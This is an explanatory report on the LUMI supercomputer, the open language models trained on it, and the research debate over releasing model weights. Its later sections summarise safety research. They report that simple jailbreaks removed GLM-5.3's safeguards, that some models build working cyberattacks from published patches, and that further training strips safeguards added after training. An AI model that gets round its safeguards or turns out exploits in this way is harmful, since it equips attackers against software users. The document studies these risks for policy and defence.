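# Public computing for open AI models: CSC's LUMI supercomputer and the debate over open weights

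## What LUMI is and who gets to train models on it

LUMI is a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, and one of the fastest in Europe. CSC – IT Center for Science, a state-backed Finnish research computing centre, hosts and runs it. Its users include weather forecasters, physicists and groups that train artificial intelligence. Several of those groups have used LUMI to train large language models that anyone can download, including FinGPT, Poro, Viking and part of the first OLMo.

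The EU and eleven European countries paid for LUMI with public money, and people disagree about whether that money should go to open models. Supporters value open models for research and as an alternative to systems that a few large companies control. Critics point out that once a model is published, nobody can recall it or decide who uses it and for what.

### Models, weights and units of computing

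A language model is a program that predicts text. Before training, software cuts the training text into tokens, pieces (often parts of words) that the model handles as single units. The model then processes billions or trillions of tokens, and after each batch the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (also called parameters) that determine its predictions. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. This training produces a base model, which can only continue a text. Most developers of chatbots train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

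Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer releases nothing else. They can then run the model on their own hardware or train it further. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can study how it was developed or try to repeat the work.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Computing centres measure time instead. A GPU hour is the use of one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training, for one hour, and LUMI's AI capacity is allocated in this unit.

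### The machine and its owners

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body, founded in 2018, that buys supercomputers and places them with national centres. Its board consists of the European Commission, 35 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025). EuroHPC owns LUMI. It paid half the cost and a consortium of countries paid the other half, VentureBeat reported. *LUMI for Business*, a CSC presentation by Lappalainen, lists ten consortium members: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. The Netherlands has since become the eleventh, as IT4Innovations announced in *The Netherlands joins the LUMI consortium*.

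The part of LUMI that matters for AI has 11,912 AMD MI250X GPUs, four in each of its 2,978 nodes (individual computers). *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) gives its peak speed as 4,562 PFLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training (one PFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second). That is about a fifth of the 16-bit peak of JUPITER, EuroHPC's machine in Germany (23,300 PFLOP/s), and a little over two-fifths of that of Alps in Switzerland (10,644 PFLOP/s).

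Training runs well below the chips' peak speed. On a single LUMI node, Raffi and colleagues found that ordinary training software took about 2.5 times as long as predicted by their timing model, which uses the chip speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Each MI250X contains two dies that software treats as separate GPUs, so some authors count eight GPUs per node and others count four.

LUMI was still a very large step up for Finnish researchers. CSC's older systems, Mahti and Puhti, have 104 GPU nodes between them. VentureBeat reported AMD's comparison for TurkuNLP, a language-technology group at the University of Turku. The group had needed half a year to train a billion-parameter model, whereas LUMI could process about 40 billion tokens in two weeks.

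### How computing time reaches a project

EuroHPC allocates half of LUMI's computing time, and the consortium countries divide the other half in proportion to what each paid, according to LUMI's *Get Started* page. Each country allocates its share under its own rules. Sweden contributed about 3.5% of the funding and has a corresponding share for Swedish research, according to NAISS, the Swedish academic computing body.

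Finland's share has been more important for language models. The work began with a pilot project in which TurkuNLP trained Finnish models on AMD chips that were then new. CSC reported that adapting the software took a lot of time, with help from LUMI's support team, AMD and the AI company Hugging Face. The group reached 75–80% of the performance it had thought achievable, it said. The group finished in early 2023, while Sampo Pyysalo, one of the researchers, estimated that the computation would have run into 2025 on smaller systems.

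The Finnish "Extreme Scale" calls, which are competitions for large blocks of the national share, followed the pilot. TurkuNLP received 2 million GPU hours through them. In the sixth call, in 2025, applicants requested three times the available GPU capacity, and sixteen projects won time after a technical and a scientific review, according to LUMI. One winner was OpenEuroLLM, a European collaboration that plans fully open models for all European languages. OpenEuroLLM (2025) reported an award of 1.5 million GPU hours over one year, for experiments on data and model design rather than for a large final model.

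On the EuroHPC half, applicants go through a more uniform procedure. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode* (2024) sets it out in steps:

1. An office at EuroHPC checks that the form and the project plan are complete.
2. The hosting centre, CSC in LUMI's case, judges whether the work is technically feasible on its machine.
3. Two independent experts score the proposal from 0 to 5 on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of the work plan. It needs at least 3 on each and at least 10 in total.
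4. EuroHPC gives time to the proposals that pass, in order of arrival, until the pool for that round is empty.
5. The project reports its results within three months of finishing.

Proposals that clear the threshold are considered in order of arrival, and a higher score does not move them up the queue. Each LUMI award under this call was fixed at 35,000 node hours, or 140,000 GPU hours, and the pool held enough for ten. The better-known LUMI models were trained with grants many times larger. EuroHPC has an Extreme Scale call for such needs, with a peer review that takes six months. There is now a separate track for AI in science, with six-month grants and a one-month review.

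Companies can get access faster through the AI Factories calls. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* lists three modes: "Playground" for beginners, with access within two working days; "Fast Lane" for up to 50,000 GPU hours, with approval within four working days; and "Large Scale" for anything above that. Small and medium-sized AI companies pay nothing for innovation work, and other firms can buy time. EuroHPC JU can give up to 30% of its access time to industrial AI and up to 25% to AI for science, a combined maximum of 55%.

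LUMI would supply about 104 million GPU hours a year if every GPU ran nonstop. The last column below compares each grant with that maximum, counting an MI250X as one GPU.

| Recipient or route | GPU hours | Share of LUMI that paid | Part of one year's maximum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPLT, an EU-funded language-technology project | 3 million | not stated | 2.9% | CSC |
| TurkuNLP, after the pilot | 2 million | Finnish | 1.9% | CSC |
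| OpenEuroLLM, 2025 | 1.5 million | Finnish | 1.4% | OpenEuroLLM |
| One award in EuroHPC's 2024 AI call | 140,000 | EuroHPC | 0.13% | EuroHPC JU |
| Fast Lane, upper limit | 50,000 | EuroHPC | 0.05% | LUMI |

A much larger figure has circulated since 2023, when the Finnish company Silo AI and TurkuNLP announced a consortium to build open European models. Tech.eu's *A consortium by SiloGen and TurkuNLP develops Europe's largest open-source LLMs* mentioned "compute access totaling approximately 15 million GPU hours". That would be about 14% of the GPU hours LUMI could deliver in a year. As worded, the figure is the total the partners had access to, not a grant to the consortium. HPLT was a partner, so the total may well include its 3 million hours, but Tech.eu gave no breakdown.

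### What users have to promise

The General Terms of Use of LUMI (2026) require users to release research results publicly, "preferably for peer review", unless a contract provides otherwise. The original 2021 text of the EU regulation behind EuroHPC (EUR-Lex) also requires users to take an open-science approach to what they learn on the machines, with an exception for small and medium-sized companies doing private innovation.

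These rules do not require users to publish their models. LUMI's terms do not mention weights, and a research group could plausibly meet them by publishing a paper on its results. A start-up can use free public computing time and keep its model private. The teams that released open models trained on LUMI did so because they wanted to, and in some cases because they had promised it to a funder or in a proposal.

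Under the regulation on EUR-Lex, use of the machines "shall focus on civilian applications", but the EU can request direct access for purposes it considers essential to its security and defence. Applicants in the 2024 AI call had to commit not to use their results for military purposes. That commitment does not bind other people who later download the weights.

Export control raises a similar difficulty. Under a mandatory annex to the terms (LUMI, 2026), the computing service is a dual-use item, meaning one with both civilian and military uses, and results can be too. Users confirm that they will not transfer software, computing results or data to countries under export restrictions or sanctions. CSC monitors compliance and must report suspected breaches to Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. The annex does not address open publication, although people in a sanctioned country may be able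 to download weights from a public website.

EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), still open in 2026, announces "a focus on ethical Artificial Intelligence" and lists large language models among the work it supports. But ethics is not one of its three criteria, which are the same as in 2024: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation.

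A search of LUMI's terms, the export annex and EuroHPC's published calls found no rule requiring anyone to assess the risk of releasing a model's weights before computing time is granted. An expert could still raise that risk under "impact", and users must obey the law, which now includes the EU's AI Act.

### CSC's reasons and the next machine

CSC has publicly favoured open models. In 2023 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, announced that it would develop OLMo with AMD and CSC. In CSC's announcement, Pekka Manninen, its director of science and technology, said that open, transparent and explainable language models were "vital for the democratization of this technology". He expected generative AI to spread through society as search engines and smartphones had. The announcement names no call and no number of GPU hours, which leaves unclear how Ai2 qualified for access,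 since an American institute does not fit the ordinary eligibility rules for either half of LUMI.

Manninen's argument is about access, but CSC also makes one about control. Its *LUMI AI Factory integrates computing, data, and AI talent* calls European language models critical for keeping competence in Europe, from the choice of data to "aligning models with social values". The Turku researchers add that international companies have little commercial interest in a language as small as Finnish, so somebody else has to train models for it. All these arguments come from promotional texts by people with a stake in LUMI, and none of them deals with misuse. The point about Finnish doesn't depend on trusting those texts, though, because the market for the language is small.

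The emphasis is moving towards companies. Since April 2025 LUMI has also served the LUMI AI Factory, one of 19 EU-backed centres that offer AI developers computing time, data and expert help. According to CSC, more than 80 Finnish companies have used LUMI. A new machine, LUMI-AI, will take over as the Factory's main computer. EuroHPC signed a €387.8 million contract for it with the manufacturer Bull in August 2026. *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond* (Helenius, 2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the deployment date. EuroHPC again pays half, and Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland pay the rest.

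CSC and EuroHPC expect LUMI-AI to have about ten times LUMI's AI capacity. If that factor applies to 16-bit arithmetic, LUMI-AI would have roughly twice JUPITER's present peak. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), the machine is primarily for start-ups and smaller companies, but the wider research community will also have access. The 2021 regulation excused those companies from open science requirements, so the number of open models may not grow as much as capacity.

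The EU does not expect machines of LUMI's class to produce the most advanced systems. The recitals of *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) describe even the best-equipped AI factories as suited to "mainly middle-range AI models". For frontier models, the Council of the European Union wants "gigafactories" with at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories. EuroHPC opened the competition to build them in July 2026.

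## The open models trained on LUMI and what was released with them

TurkuNLP's pilot project on LUMI produced a family of Finnish models called FinGPT (unrelated to the financial model of the same name). Poro, Viking and the first OLMo followed. Most public information about these models comes from their developers' papers and model cards, which are short descriptions posted with the weights. These documents describe data and engineering in detail but contain much less about safety.

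### FinGPT and the move to AMD chips

In *FinGPT* (2023), Luukkonen, Komulainen and colleagues describe two ways of making a large Finnish model. They trained seven models from scratch on Finnish text alone, with 186 million to 13 billion parameters. They also continued training BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that had been trained on 46 languages but not Finnish, and called the result BLUUMI.

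The group first had to adapt its training software to LUMI's AMD chips, which use a programming platform called ROCm. Most open training programs are written for NVIDIA chips and rely on NVIDIA's platform, CUDA. They often contain kernels, small routines written in CUDA for speed. The group started with Megatron-DeepSpeed, the framework used to train BLOOM. Megatron-DeepSpeed spreads a model over many GPUs by dividing single layers among several chips, putting successive layers on different chips, and running copies of that whole arrangement on different batches of text. The researchers made the CUDA kernels work on AMD chips and used AMD's libraries for matrix arithmetic and for communication between chips, with a plug-in for LUMI's fast network.

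CSC later tested the same framework on a model of 140 billion parameters. In LUMI's *Scaling the pre-training of large language models of >100B parameters*, Väinö Hatanpää of CSC found that each GPU kept 80% of its throughput when the number of GPUs rose 16-fold, to 3,072. The test used a feature that real training runs on LUMI could not yet use, so the 80% figure slightly overstates what those runs could achieve.

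The amount of Finnish text available was the harder limit. The group collected web crawls, news archives, forum posts, Wikipedia and books, then removed duplicates, toxic passages and personal data. This left 38 billion tokens, including extra copies of the best sources. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens, so it went through the same text about eight times.

To test the models, the researchers built FIN-bench, a set of 3,919 Finnish questions and tasks, mostly translated from an English benchmark and corrected by hand. The best earlier Finnish model scored 38.5%, and the best FinGPT model beat it by more than 10 points. BLUUMI beat the original BLOOM by 12 to 18 points, and its performance in English did not change significantly.

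Larger models usually score higher, but the 8-billion-parameter FinGPT outscored the 13-billion one. Luukkonen and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a big model that sees the same text many times can fit it too closely and do worse on new tasks. They estimate that about 10 billion parameters may be the limit for training on Finnish alone. That is a reasonable guess, but the gap was under one point in a later comparison, and the 13B model still predicted unseen Finnish text slightly better than the 8B model did, whereas plain overfitting should have made it worse at that too.

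The group also ran three tests related to safety:

- **Alignment.** Each item offers two replies, and the model should prefer the more helpful, honest or harmless one. All the models scored close to chance, and they did particularly badly on helpfulness. The researchers expected this of base models.
- **Toxicity.** The models wrote text with no prompt at all, and a classifier marked about 2% of it as toxic. That is less than half the rate of an earlier Finnish family whose developer had not filtered the training text. But the group had used the same classifier to filter FinGPT's training data, so any kind of abuse it misses could get past both checks. The researchers checked only a small sample by hand.
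- **Gender bias.** The 13B model completed sentences giving the name of a person in a certain occupation. Its choices of male and female names broadly matched the real split in Finnish labour statistics.

The developers concluded that the models were suitable for research and as a base for further work, but not for direct use in products or in decisions such as hiring. They put the models online for anyone to download.

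### Poro and Viking

For their next model, the Turku researchers and Silo AI got around the shortage of Finnish text by adding other languages. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. The researchers used 32 billion tokens of Finnish four times, because earlier research suggested that further repetition quickly loses value. Finnish still made up only about 13% of the training data, while slightly over half was English and about a third was programming code. Another 8 billion tokens, under 1%, were pairs of Finnish and English translations, included to help the model connect the two languages.

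The run used 128 LUMI nodes, or 512 MI250X GPUs, and processed 174,378 tokens a second. At that rate, a trillion tokens take 66 days without interruptions. The upload dates in LumiOpen's *Poro-34B* (2023) are consistent with this rate. The partners, who publish as LumiOpen, posted the 500-billion-token checkpoint on 1 December 2023 and the 700-billion-token one 13 days later. The whole run comes to about 816,000 GPU hours, or around 0.8% of what LUMI could supply in a year.

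Poro scored 66.3 on FIN-bench, against 49.7 for the best FinGPT model. It had passed FinGPT after a tenth of its training. The gain over BLUUMI was smaller. *How LLM models are trained on LUMI* (Kallio, 2024) gives scores of 59% for BLUUMI and 66% for Poro.

These scores don't show that the extra languages caused the improvement. Poro was more than four times the size of the best FinGPT model and was trained on over three times as many tokens, and the developers lacked the resources to test these causes separately. FIN-bench is also a weak test of Finnish. Llama 33B, a mainly English model from Meta, writes poor Finnish but scored 53.4, higher than FinGPT.

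Luukkonen and colleagues noticed this and had GPT-4 compare Finnish texts by different models. It rated Llama's text above Poro's in only 2% of cases. But it rated the 8B FinGPT model's news text above Poro's in 52% of cases, with 12% ties, and the two were about even on academic text. So Poro was much better than FinGPT at answering questions in Finnish but no better at writing it. Poro also translated short sentences very well, scoring 37.6 on one standard English-to-Finnish test, against 37.3 for Google Translate and 35.3 for GPT-4.

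Viking extended the approach to Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. It comes in three sizes, the largest with 33 billion parameters. LumiOpen's model card, *Viking 33B*, lists 2 trillion training tokens and 1,024 MI250X GPUs, twice as many of each as for Poro. In the card, LumiOpen promises full details of the data "soon" and evaluation results with the final model. It has since posted the last checkpoint, at 2 trillion tokens, but has added neither to the card.

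### OLMo's two runs

According to the 2023 announcement on the LUMI website, Ai2 and CSC planned to release OLMo in early 2024 as a model with 70 billion parameters. *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) instead presented models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Ai2 called them a first step towards larger models in its release post, *OLMo*.

Ai2 trained the 7B model twice to check that its code worked equally well on AMD and NVIDIA chips. One run used up to 256 LUMI nodes, with 1,024 AMD MI250X GPUs. The other used 216 NVIDIA A100 GPUs from MosaicML, which is owned by Databricks. Both runs used the same text in the same order, with slightly different batch sizes. After 2 trillion tokens, the two models performed almost identically on Ai2's tests. This is good evidence that training on LUMI does not make a model worse, though it does not compare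 the speed or cost of the two systems.

The LUMI run, which produced OLMo-7B-Twin-2T, had brief instabilities that the A100 run lacked. Ai2 attributes them to a bad random starting point for the weights. The LUMI GPUs used about 30% more electricity, 135 megawatt-hours compared with 104. But Ai2 counted zero carbon emissions for LUMI, which runs on hydropower, and about 70 tonnes for the A100 run in Australia.

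Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 7B* lists four versions of the 7B model, of which only "OLMo 7B Twin 2T" was trained on LUMI. The other three are different points in the A100 run. They include the main release, the one most people mean by "OLMo 7B", which Ai2 trained further, to about 2.5 trillion tokens. A tag in the Twin model's training log mentions MosaicML, which could mislead, but the file paths in Ai2's *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* (2024) contain "mitchish-lumi", which matches the card.

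Ai2's best-known safety result for OLMo therefore concerns the A100 model. Groeneveld and colleagues gave it prompts meant to draw out hateful text about particular groups, and the base model produced toxic text 81.4% of the time. The rate fell to 14.4% after training on examples of good answers, and to 1.7% after further training on preferences between pairs of answers.

The 81.4% is not comparable with FinGPT's 2%, because FinGPT had no prompt pushing it towards abuse. But the figures do show how much of a chatbot's restraint comes from training after the base model. Ai2 published all three versions, so anyone can download the one without that training.

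### What outsiders received

Outsiders cannot fully reproduce FinGPT's training because about 9% of its text is material that copyright let the group use but not share. This text came from the National Library of Finland, which provided some 30,000 e-books and an archive of newspaper sites and other Finnish web pages. The group regretted the restriction but chose better data over reproducibility.

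Poro's developers left out the library texts. Others can obtain the remaining sources, although two of the news archives come through the Language Bank of Finland, which offers them for research.

| Model | Weights | Training data | Training code | Intermediate checkpoints | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinGPT and BLUUMI | Yes | Mostly available; library texts withheld | Yes | None reported | Described as "openly available" |
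| Poro 34B | Yes | Available, some of it for research use | Yes | Yes, throughout training | Apache 2.0 |
| Viking | Yes | Main sources known, exact mix unpublished | Unclear | Every 100 billion tokens | Apache 2.0 |
| OLMo 7B and its Twin | Yes | Yes, including the exact order | Yes | Every 1,000 training steps | Apache 2.0 |

Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. OLMo clearly counts as fully open, and so does Poro if one accepts the research-only archives.

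Viking is harder to classify. Silo AI's *Viking 33B* describes the model as "fully open source" and its training framework as open too. The European Open Source AI Index's *Viking* (2026), an independent record maintained by Dutch researchers, lists no published training code and no exact data. By that record, Viking is an open-weight model with unusually good checkpoints.

The Poro and OLMo teams used similar arguments to defend publishing their models. Luukkonen and colleagues argued that a model of Poro's size and training duration adds no frontier capability and no "new classes of risk". Groeneveld and colleagues accepted that people might use OLMo to cause harm, but pointed out that a stricter licence would not remove the risk because comparable models were already available under permissive ones.

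Neither paper reports tests for misuse, but estimates of training compute support the point about scale. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training Poro took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP and training Viking 33B took about 4 × 10^23. Even Viking's total is about one twenty-fifth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

### Poro 2 and other later models

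AMD bought Silo AI in August 2024. The next year, AMD Silo AI and TurkuNLP released Poro 2, which they made by continuing to train the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on LUMI to improve the models' Finnish. According to AMD Silo AI's *Poro 2 70B Base Model Card*, the larger model was trained on a further 165 billion tokens. By the same estimate as before, that took about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the compute used to train Poro 34B, even though the model is twice the size.

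Building on Llama brought this saving but made Poro 2 less open. Meta has not disclosed Llama's training data, so nobody outside the company can examine most of what Poro 2 learned from. The base model is released under Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License, and LumiOpen's *Poro 2 70B Instruct Model Card* (2025) lists the Llama 3.3 version for the instruction-tuned model. The European Open Source AI Index's *Poro* (2026) notes that the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences, does not recognise the Llama 3.3 licence. The partners did publish their own instruction data.

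AMD Silo AI still describes the Poro 2 base model as "fully open source". It uses the same words in *Llama Poro 2 Long Base*, the model card for a 2026 version that can handle 128,000 tokens at once instead of 8,000. "Open-weight" would be more accurate for both models.

Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, also used LUMI to train TildeOpen, a model of about 30 billion parameters for European languages, and released the weights in 2025. OpenEuroLLM's award covered only experiments, so the project may train any large final model on another machine.

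### How much depended on LUMI

None of these projects tested whether its model would have existed without LUMI. The evidence that the models depended on LUMI is indirect, and it is stronger for the Finnish models than for OLMo.

"This would never have been possible without a system like LUMI," Sampo Pyysalo said of FinGPT in LUMI's *Research group created the largest Finnish language model ever* (2023). He was comparing LUMI with smaller systems, and did not consider renting chips or using a large machine abroad. His claim is believable if it is about the computers Finland had at the time, since Poro alone used more GPU nodes than CSC's older systems had combined, for more than two months.

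A LUMI news item called the machine "critical" to OLMo's pre-training work. That is hard to reconcile with the model card, since the main model came from the A100 run. LUMI may have mattered more for the experiments that informed the model's design. Groeneveld and colleagues credit the partnership with AMD and CSC, along with Harvard's Kempner Institute, for making the "experimental components" of the work possible, but they do not say how many of the design experiments ran on LUMI.

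Ai2 trained the next generation, OLMo 2, on two clusters of NVIDIA chips in Texas and Iowa rather than on LUMI. It has continued to release its models openly, and its *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* again promises all code, checkpoints and training details.

The training software is easier to trace to LUMI than the models are. The Poro team reused the FinGPT group's AMD version of Megatron-DeepSpeed, and Viking's developers used a modified version of the same framework. Anyone with AMD chips can build on the published code. AMD also benefits because it sells the chips. In its release note for Viking 33B, Silo AI presents the model partly as a demonstration of what AMD's chips can do.

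## What the evidence says about the risks and research value of open models

Ai2 and the Poro team defended their releases by comparing their models with existing ones. The comparison matters because a release is permanent. The developer cannot see who runs the weights or make anyone switch to a corrected version, and users can remove the safeguards trained into the model.

### The case for holding some models back

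In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) used these facts to argue for restriction. They accepted that open-sourcing had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, and thought that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the most dangerous level. They worried that "highly capable" models, which do a broad range of mental tasks as well as people or better, might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

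Much of Seger and colleagues' case depends on whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. In ordinary software it usually does, since many people look for bugs and developers can fix them. Seger and colleagues expected this to reverse as AI models improve, because flaws in a trained model take a lot of time and money to study and are often hard to fix, and a malicious user has every reason to keep the flawed version. They recommended that developers of more capable models release them in stages or give researchers and auditors controlled access. Developers could release the weights later, once society was better protected.

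Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked instead about marginal risk: how much harm does a release make possible beyond what existing models and other sources already allow? They wanted any analysis of misuse to do six things:

1. Name the threat and the likely attacker.
2. Describe the risk as it would be without open models.
3. Describe the defences that would exist without open models.
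4. Show what open models add.
5. Ask how easily defences could adapt.
6. State its assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies against this list, including the one by Seger and colleagues, and found six incomplete. They said this meant that none of the six showed an increased risk by itself, though it did not make the studies wrong.

They then assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models let non-experts make such pictures of specific people and had already caused clear harm.

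The two papers' conclusions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Seger and colleagues wrote mostly about future models, while Kapoor and colleagues assessed the evidence up to early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues based their low rating for software flaws on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not much change the balance between attackers and defenders. They also warned that their framework cannot settle whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

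### OLMo and the argument from what is already public

Ai2's argument was right about OLMo, and both papers support the model's release. With 7 billion parameters, OLMo was not highly capable in Seger and colleagues' sense, and someone who wanted to misuse it could have downloaded a similar model elsewhere.

The argument that a comparable model is already public does not work as a general rule, because developers can make it for every new release. Suppose each new open model adds 5% to what an attacker can do, and each developer compares its model only with the previous one. After fifteen releases the attacker's abilities have doubled, and every developer could truthfully say that a comparable model was already public.

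Kapoor and colleagues' framework avoids this problem if people apply it strictly. Its baseline is the risks and defences that would exist without open models, so it excludes earlier open releases. Ai2's comparison was an easier test. It shows that withholding OLMo would have achieved little, but not that open models as a group are safe.

Another possible baseline is the best closed models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the most intensive checks for open releases that exceed them. It also warns that a comparison on release day cannot settle how much harm may follow, partly because others can train the model further. The threshold seems too high. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a user, so an open model with the same or somewhat weaker abilities can still add risk. Seger and colleagues had already cautioned that a model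 behind the frontier may be dangerous.

For Poro, the comparison also has to account for language, because a similar English model would be of little use for writing scam messages in Finnish. But Poro probably added little there either, since Google Translate was about as good at translating into Finnish.

### Filtering hazardous text out of the training data

One possible remedy is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, so that removing its safeguards reveals less. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology that could be relevant to weapons. The researchers came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens and varied how they filtered the text.

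The full filter had two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist biology vocabulary. About 92% of documents were not flagged and went straight into the training set. A small language model then classified the rest. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. Even the version that used the most compute added less than 1% to training compute.

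The team measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The "mixed" filter below was strict for the first 500 billion tokens and used both stages for the last 50 billion.

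| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Mixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Threat-related biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge and reasoning, average | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing scores about 25%, so the filtered models knew almost nothing on the harder version. Their general abilities barely changed.

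The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on related scientific text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which a legitimate user might do, quickly weakened the added safeguards but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

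The protection failed when the information came from outside the model. When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it well. A model connected to a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same tool could read the passage without the model's help. That is a fair point about single facts, but it is less reassuring for a very capable model, which could combine many sources and explain them to a beginner. Adding a second safeguard after training helped, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

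The models in this experiment were also small and weak by current standards, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a plan. Still, filtering costs little enough that a public project could afford it. A model such as Viking would need filters that work in each of its languages, and the researchers list the many languages of web text as one reason filtering is hard.

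### How far open models were behind in late 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open models lag behind closed ones. He took an open model's score on an index of benchmarks and looked for the first publicly available closed model to match it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that model's score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a higher-scoring open model appears.

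Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. On an index from the research group Epoch AI, the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Scores on public tests may therefore overstate how well open models perform. All these figures exclude models that closed labs have built but not released.

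In cybersecurity, open models lag the best closed models by around half a year. In an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

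Defenders can use such a delay. In 2026 Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This was close to the controlled access that Seger and colleagues had recommended. Five months after announcing that model, Anthropic published an assessment of GLM-5.3, which anyone can download and which can also build complete attacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, while also helping defenders.

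Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, but a test by Epoch AI had a similar result. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied the time between when a security fix is published and when the update reaches users' computers. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks at roughly $1,000 each.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with open models. Lee's result comes from a researcher's test, so it isn't evidence of criminal use either, but it makes the old low rating hard to defend for today's best open models. Defenders with equally good tools are still exposed if their updates reach users too slowly.

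Moonshot tried to limit this kind of risk in Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* the results of the company's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

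Moonshot said it made the cuts so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. It reported that a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. Ai2 made the same argument, but this time it concerns a model capable enough to break into real software. K3.1 Pro added little to what public models could already do, but the best of those models were by then far more capable than Kimi K3.

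The *Deep Ignorance* results don't show how long Moonshot's cuts would last, because O'Brien and colleagues filtered their text from the beginning of training. Moonshot's cuts probably affected only a later stage, since Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro in its Kimi launch post as K3 with much more training on top.

The models trained on LUMI are far below this level. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about 90 times as many as Viking 33B and more than 400 times as many as OLMo 7B. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability, and the LUMI models' developers have not reported hacking scores that would allow a direct comparison. But even Poro 2 70B, probably the most capable of the group, gets most of its ability from a Llama model that Meta released in 2024. The findings on GLM-5.3 and Kimi are therefore not evidence against the LUMI releases.

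### Safety research that needed more than weights

The research case for openness partly depends on what a developer publishes besides the weights. According to Kapoor and colleagues, weights are essential for several kinds of research on models' inner workings and security. They also let researchers repeat an experiment on the same model, which may be impossible once a company retires a closed one. But studying how bias in the training text becomes bias in the model requires the text too.

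In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether developers are right to remove toxic text before training. They used OLMo's smallest design to train a series of 1-billion-parameter models on different proportions of clean and toxic text, then examined how each one represented toxicity internally.

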